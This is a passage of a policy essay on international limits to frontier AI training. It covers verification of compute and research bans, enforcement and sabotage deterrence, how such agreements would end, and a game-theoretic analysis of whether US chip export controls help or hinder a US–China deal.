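The strongest technical objection to a limit on training FLOP is that better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to train a model. The draft agreement cites an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 16 H100s two years today would take the same chips 27 days in three years' time. In five years, an unmonitored cluster of that size could train a model as capable as one that now requires 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered ordinary consumers' computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of seven.

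The MIRI researchers propose restricting the research itself, though they say this is normally a bad idea. One objection is that research is much harder to detect than chips. Many useful experiments need fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research. Auditors could work inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Software could screen a company's code and report only suspected violations. Probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview many of them. Anyone who found a better method in secret would expose it by using it on the large monitored clusters, where only approved training methods are allowed.

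Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because law-abiding people and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, the training compute needed for a given ability would halve every 6 to 63 years instead of every seven or eight months. The guess is speculative, and progress might not slow in proportion, but even a ban that some people evade could keep the FLOP limit useful for much longer.

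AI systems that can do AI research would undermine much of this verification. A secret project now needs human experts, who may defect or confess. Once AI can replace them, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. For this reason, Scher considers hidden data centres the most difficult problem and recommends keeping models with such abilities from spreading. A research ban would therefore work better if governments adopted it before AI companies finish automating their own research.

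### What inspectors would learn

Checks this thorough would also show each government much about the other's industry and armed forces. This trade-off between transparency and security has prevented other arms agreements. A developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data for any training run above 10²² FLOP. The MIRI researchers accept that secrets might leak. Their draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices, and at sensitive military sites it allows more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Baker and colleagues would go further by having trusted machines examine the data, so that inspectors learn little more than whether a rule has been broken.

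Verifying limits without exposing secrets might be easier for AI than it was for missiles, because a computer can check a file without showing it to anybody. But each side would have to trust that the checking machine had no hidden flaw, and both have skilled hackers and reasons to plant one. Limiting companies to an approved list of methods may help, since there would be fewer new methods to steal, though their data and model weights would still be worth stealing.

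A government that tracks researchers and can switch off chips remotely could also use those powers against domestic critics or competitors. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown. The MIRI researchers argue that an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of a few people. Their argument will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence soon.

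### What follows a breach

Under the draft agreement, countries would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the offender's AI development. The agreement's Council could not impose penalties on the United States or China if that country objected, because proactive decisions require consensus. In the most serious case, a violation by one of these two powers, the other would have to act against it on its own.

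Either could also resume development. The threat is credible because both would still have their chips, but a cheater could move quickly for the same reason. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more. They chose to keep both so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a stronger arrangement in which each signatory holds a digital key that the others' data centres need. Any signatory could stop AI development everywhere by withholding its key. Without such a system, Finke expects a great power's main reason to comply to be the damage that cheating would do to its reputation.

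A harsher response is sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and escalate to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already exists because large AI projects are easy to damage. They want governments to make deterrence more stable by discussing in advance what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and permitting some inspection.

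Critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence works. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no clear event marks the moment when an AI project becomes decisive, so a rival might strike too early or too late. Sabotage might only delay a project with backup copies and other sites. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

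Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that deterrence has never required perfectly clear red lines, and that rival governments can see much of what AI companies do. The second point is true for now, but rivals would see less if companies adopted security strict enough to keep a great power from stealing their models. The danger of war is a harder objection to answer, and probably the best reason to prefer an agreement that would let governments check a suspicion by inspection before acting on it.

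An agreement would not remove the threat of sabotage. The MIRI researchers point out that chips are easier to disable when they are gathered at declared sites, which could discourage countries from breaking out of the agreement. A register of those sites would also give each country a list of targets, as the Baruch Plan's survey of uranium mines would have done.

### How the limits would end

The MIRI researchers would lift the restrictions once safety research had a record of success over many years and experts agreed that the methods worked. They also mention controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop AI further. They leave the details open.

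Finke examined how comparable treaties end, including the NPT, START I and the Washington Naval Treaty, and found that none of them sets a test for deciding that its purpose has been achieved. They mostly set a term or let a member withdraw. Finke grades several ways of ending limits on AI. A fixed date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is a poor guide to whether AI has become safe, and companies that expected the limits to lapse could prepare to speed up development as soon as they did. Progress in safety and preparedness is the only condition Finke rates highly for accuracy, but it is much harder to define. In one contest, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers and never succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the contest to the public, several people did so within five days.

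Finke therefore recommends capping training immediately and letting the parties settle the conditions for raising the cap later. The cap would last five years, while a new organisation worked out those conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

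The agreement's short term should make it easier for cautious governments to join, but it also gives an advantage to whichever party most wants to resume, since that party could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the members might approve the conditions, which would stop a small member from blocking them. This would not help much with the United States or China, since neither is likely to let other countries decide when its limits change.

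## Whether denial helps or hinders an agreement

Any negotiation over limits on frontier AI today would take place while the United States is withholding chips from China. Supporters of the chip controls often argue that they make an agreement easier to reach, while critics often argue that they are one of the main reasons there is no agreement. If denial helps, the United States should tighten its controls before talks begin, but if it hinders, the United States should offer to loosen them.

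### Reasons to expect each effect

The most familiar argument for denial is that it creates leverage, because a state can offer access to chips as a concession only if it has been withholding them. Under the MIRI draft agreement, for example, countries that accepted inspection could buy chips from other members. Denial may also make restraint safer, because a leader whose rival is well behind and short of chips can pause with less risk that a secret project will overtake it. Export controls also keep advanced chips in fewer countries, so inspectors have fewer places to visit.

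Denying technology to a rival gives a state leverage only if the rival wants the goods and the state will trade them for limits on AI. In 2025 the United States instead eased chip controls in exchange for minerals. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes the controls as changing from a narrow security tool into an instrument of trade policy. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) criticizes the United States for then offering better chips for little in return, and says China did not even want them. China had leverage too. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage for fear of upsetting the trade truce.

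The main argument that denial hinders an agreement is that it makes the rival suspicious. If a state has spent years trying to keep its rival behind, the rival will tend to see a proposed limit as another attempt to do so. Chinese officials turned the 2024 Geneva talks towards export controls, though that may have been partly a bargaining tactic.

Denial can also make chips harder to count. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the Biden administration's controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Inspectors could use sales records to count American chips in a Malaysian data centre, but they would depend on records from China to count Chinese chips in a Chinese one. Smuggled chips are even harder to count, because their owners are already hiding them. The middle estimate for smuggling into China in 2024 was 140,000 chips. If they were all H100s, any 1,000 of them could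 break the MIRI draft's training limit in 12 days.

A lead can also make the leader less willing to compromise. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a weak one in 1946 because they expected decades of American dominance.

These effects can all occur at once, so what matters is how large each one is.

### Gan's model of a pause

Gan puts some of the effects on a common scale. His model divides the follower's progress between its own research and diffusion, the knowledge that leaks from the leader and dwindles as the gap closes. Let u be the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If its own research runs at a constant speed, and the follower was keeping pace until then,

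catch-up time ÷ original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where ln is the natural logarithm. A follower that relies entirely on its own research has a ratio of 1, so if it is six months behind it catches up in six months. If it gets 80% of its progress from diffusion, u is 4 and the ratio is about 2. This is close to Gan's main example, where a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader.

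Suppose the two countries then agree to pause. The response window is the time the leader has to discover a secret advance and restart its own programme before the follower draws level. Gan assigns each country these payoffs, in arbitrary units:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances

If a country discovers cheating in time, it restarts and both end up racing. With p as the chance of timely discovery, cheating does not pay so long as

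p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%. This is a low bar. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so a cautious rival would probably want better monitoring than the model requires.

Halving the response window doubles the monitoring needed for the same chance of discovery. At the price Gan assumes, enough monitoring costs each country about 10.3 divided by the window in months. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, which is what each gains from pausing together instead of racing.

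| Situation | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| After 18.9 months | 6.9 months | 1.50 | Only just |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |
| Start of the pause, follower with the leader's compute | 4.4 months | 2.33 | No |

The window shrinks as compute grows during the pause, so in the main example the countries can sustain cooperation only until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they can sustain it until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret project to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, they cannot start cooperating.

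Gan also considers an agreement that commits the follower to doing as much safety research as the leader. This makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable, so it lasts longer, until month 25.5.

Lower monitoring costs matter even more between near equals. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, the 4.4-month window is too short for an agreement to begin at the original monitoring cost. An agreement can begin if that cost is halved, but by Gan's equations it would last only about five months.

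### What the model implies for denial

Denial lengthens catch-up time in the model, though not by much. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by 25%, as chip controls might, raises catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Using better secrecy to halve diffusion raises it to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months at first, but would presumably add more over a long pause, because growing compute shrinks the window. Gan does not estimate whether real controls could achieve any of these reductions.

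The follower's expectations can cancel part of this gain. In the main example, each country expects half of the control over the future if the two race. Suppose that denial convinces both that the leader would get 55%. The follower now has less to protect by keeping the agreement, while a successful breakout would still win it everything. It is therefore more tempted to cheat, and the response window must be at least 8.9 months instead of 6.9. This is a mild version of the trap argument, and combining Gan's figures shows how it compares with the benefits of denial:

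| Follower's position at the start | Leader's expected share | Catch-up time | Window needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 50% | 12.0 months | 6.9 months | 5.1 months |
| Own research 25% slower | 50% | 13.5 months | 6.9 months | 6.6 months |
| Own research 25% slower | 55% | 13.5 months | 8.9 months | 4.6 months |
| Diffusion halved | 50% | 14.9 months | 6.9 months | 8.0 months |
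| Diffusion halved | 55% | 14.9 months | 8.9 months | 6.0 months |

With these numbers, a small shift in expectations outweighs the benefit of slowing the follower's research, but not the benefit of halving diffusion.

Self-reliance has a larger effect. Gan compares followers that are all six months behind and start at the same speed, but rely on diffusion to different degrees. If diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress instead of 81%, the last month of sustainable cooperation falls from 18.9 to 8.0. Gan does not apply this result to export controls. But if the controls push China to build a research base that depends less on American ideas and chips, they could make a pause much harder to sustain, even if the visible gap stays the same.

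Two of the arguments for denial also conflict in the model. The United States could offer China chips in exchange for an agreement, or rely on China's chip shortage to make the agreement safe. If it sold China enough chips to match U.S. compute, the response window would fall to 4.4 months and the agreement would need far more monitoring. The United States could avoid this only by selling fewer chips or by placing them where inspectors could monitor their use.

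The two governments' beliefs about how dangerous AI is matter more than any of these factors. Most of the gain from cooperating comes from Gan's assumption that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both race and 10% if both pause. If both governments instead thought it was 10% whatever they did, and the other inputs stayed the same, cooperation would require a response window of about 49 months, which is longer than any plausible amount of denial would provide. Very high risk can also make cooperation harder. In the AI Futures Project scenario behind Gan's model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and for the first six months the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible during that period, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

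These results come from one working paper with assumed payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides some of the values behind these payoffs. He also treats the growth of compute as given, so the follower in his model cannot respond to denial by building more chip factories. The model can show what would happen if controls led to self-reliance, but not whether they do. Racing also remains a possible outcome even when cooperation would be beneficial, because each country may expect the other to cheat.

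Gan models cheating by the leader in much less detail and simply assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4. A country short of chips would have good reason to worry about this, since it might be unable to catch up after discovering that the leader had cheated.

Gan leaves out the harm that transparency can do to security. Including it would probably make every end date above earlier and weaken the case for secrecy in particular, because a leader that relies on halving diffusion needs to keep its methods from the follower, while an agreement may require it to show inspectors how it trains its models.

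### Trade and arms control in the Cold War

American presidents tried several times to change Soviet behaviour by loosening or tightening trade, an approach known as linkage.

The main attempt to loosen restrictions came in October 1972, five months after SALT I, when the two governments signed a trade agreement that promised Soviet goods normal American tariffs. Congress then passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975 and denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement within days. Jewish emigration, which the amendment's sponsors wanted to increase, had already begun to fall, and it dropped from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Better trade did not make Soviet policy elsewhere more cautious either, as the Soviet Union supported Cuba's intervention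 in Angola later in 1975.

Tightening controls was no more effective. In July 1978 President Carter blocked the sale of a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS to protest the trials of dissidents, including Anatoly Shcharansky, but Shcharansky stayed in prison until 1986. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter suspended high-technology sales and embargoed grain, but Soviet troops stayed in the country for nine years.

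But these disputes did little damage to arms control. The SALT II negotiations continued after the trade agreement collapsed, and produced a treaty in 1979. After the invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay approving the treaty, but both countries broadly kept to its limits until 1986. On 18 June 1982 President Reagan extended his pipeline sanctions to foreign companies, and talks on long-range nuclear weapons opened in Geneva eleven days later. The two governments signed the INF Treaty in the same year as the Toshiba scandal.

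Denial damaged trust on at least one occasion. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with Gorbachev once it was ready. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery. He had other objections to missile defence, so the technology embargo probably did not decide the outcome, but it gave him a good reason to doubt the promise. An American promise to share the benefits of advanced AI would face the same doubt in Beijing while the chip controls were in force.

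The best historical argument that denial helps concerns a much longer period. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that isolation from international production and technology made the arms race ever more expensive for the Soviet Union, and so helped persuade its leaders to wind it down. The argument is plausible, but the Soviet Union chose much of that isolation itself, and the pressure took decades to build, which is longer than those who want an agreement before AI becomes much more capable expect to have.

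During the Cold War, technology denial and arms control mostly covered different things. CoCom withheld machine tools and computers, while the treaties limited missiles and warheads, so negotiators could discuss one without the other. The United States now withholds the same chips that an AI agreement would have to count. Negotiators would find it much harder to separate the two, so denial could be both a stronger bargaining tool and a bigger obstacle.

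### Whether to tighten first or relax first

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), is the best-known proposal to combine the two strategies. He wants developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Outside evaluators would first work inside each AI company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with others, including China.

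Amodei would keep denying China technology in the meantime. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes him asking Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and adds that he wants action against smuggling and remote access. He has argued for chip controls for years. In January 2025, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. A year later, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

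Gan's model supports part of this reasoning, since a leader that is further ahead can slow down for longer. It is less clear why China would join a slowdown that leaves it behind. Amodei may still be right, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, so his argument calls for independent evidence. The most useful evidence would be China making better offers after the United States tightens its controls. The events of November 2026 are a weak test. The United States restricted remote access to chips, and four days later Trump and Xi promised "joint guardrails". The new rule did not stop them from talking, but they did not specify any limits.

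In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want to extend the American lead, to gain time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations. They would develop verification technology and prepare the diplomacy at the same time, partly because they are not yet sure slowing AI development is worthwhile. This combination has an advantage over tightening controls alone, because in Gan's model cheaper monitoring extends an agreement by more than a year. It would still be hard to tell whether the lead was being used for safety, so supporters could set a test in advance, such as what share of their computing power American companies move from improving capabilities to safety research.

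*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from the view that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States should seek a mutual deal and be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get one. This proposal meets the trap objection better than Amodei's does, because it uses denial to reach terms that China could accept. But the threat would work only if China expected to lose more from it than the United States would, and the rare-earth dispute of 2025 suggests that China does not expect this. Kyle Chan, quoted by NDTV, warns that Beijing now has stronger ways to retaliate and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components.

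Other supporters of denial give priority to the lead itself. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. Tarun Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told the Senate that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Trump also wants to stay ahead and has rejected calls for his government to slow AI development, saying that a slowdown could let China overtake the United States.

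Advocates of pursuing a decisive lead, meaning one large enough to make an agreement unnecessary, need to show that a lead of a few months can become permanent, that the leader could develop very powerful AI safely while hurrying, and that its rival would not resort to sabotage. The gap has averaged about seven months since 2023, which is weak evidence of a lead becoming decisive.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues the opposite, that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. Cooperation could let both countries obtain transformative AI at about the same time, so that neither dominates the other. The commentary and Gan's results address different problems, so they don't necessarily conflict. Near equals may have the most reason to agree, because neither can count on winning, but also the least time to catch each other cheating. If the commentary is right about their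 motives, the practical obstacle is the cost of monitoring, and better inspection technology would help an agreement more than another year of chip controls.

Critics of the export controls want them to be narrower or want the rivalry behind them to be less hostile. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan described the controls as a "high fence around a small yard", which, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, means cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance. Triolo, in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, accepts export controls as an important tool but wants clearer definitions and limits that adapt to the industry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief that the first to reach something like AGI wins everything. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures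 look aggressive to another and provoke a dangerous response.

People who want to relax the controls to help negotiations need to show that China would offer something on AI in return, or at least slow its drive for self-reliance. China did neither when the United States allowed sales of H20 and H200 chips in 2025 and 2026, and restricted purchases instead. This counts against the hope that relaxation alone will restore trust. It is weaker evidence about a direct exchange, because the United States did not offer those chips in return for limits on AI.

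China's official response to Amodei's essay was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as KPBS reports. A senior Chinese security official also accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. These statements fit the trap argument, but officials would have reason to make them even if China had no interest in limits on any terms. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now works at Tsinghua University, made a milder version of the argument in Paris in February 2025, saying that worsening relations were getting in the way of cooperation on AI risks.

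China could show that the chip controls are the real obstacle only by saying what limits and inspections it would accept if the United States lifted them. The United States could run a smaller test by licensing a batch of chips for one Chinese data centre, on condition that inspectors could count them and check what they were being used to train. If China accepted, that would be evidence that the United States can gain transparency by offering chips it now withholds. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because China might object to the inspectors or simply prefer its own chips.
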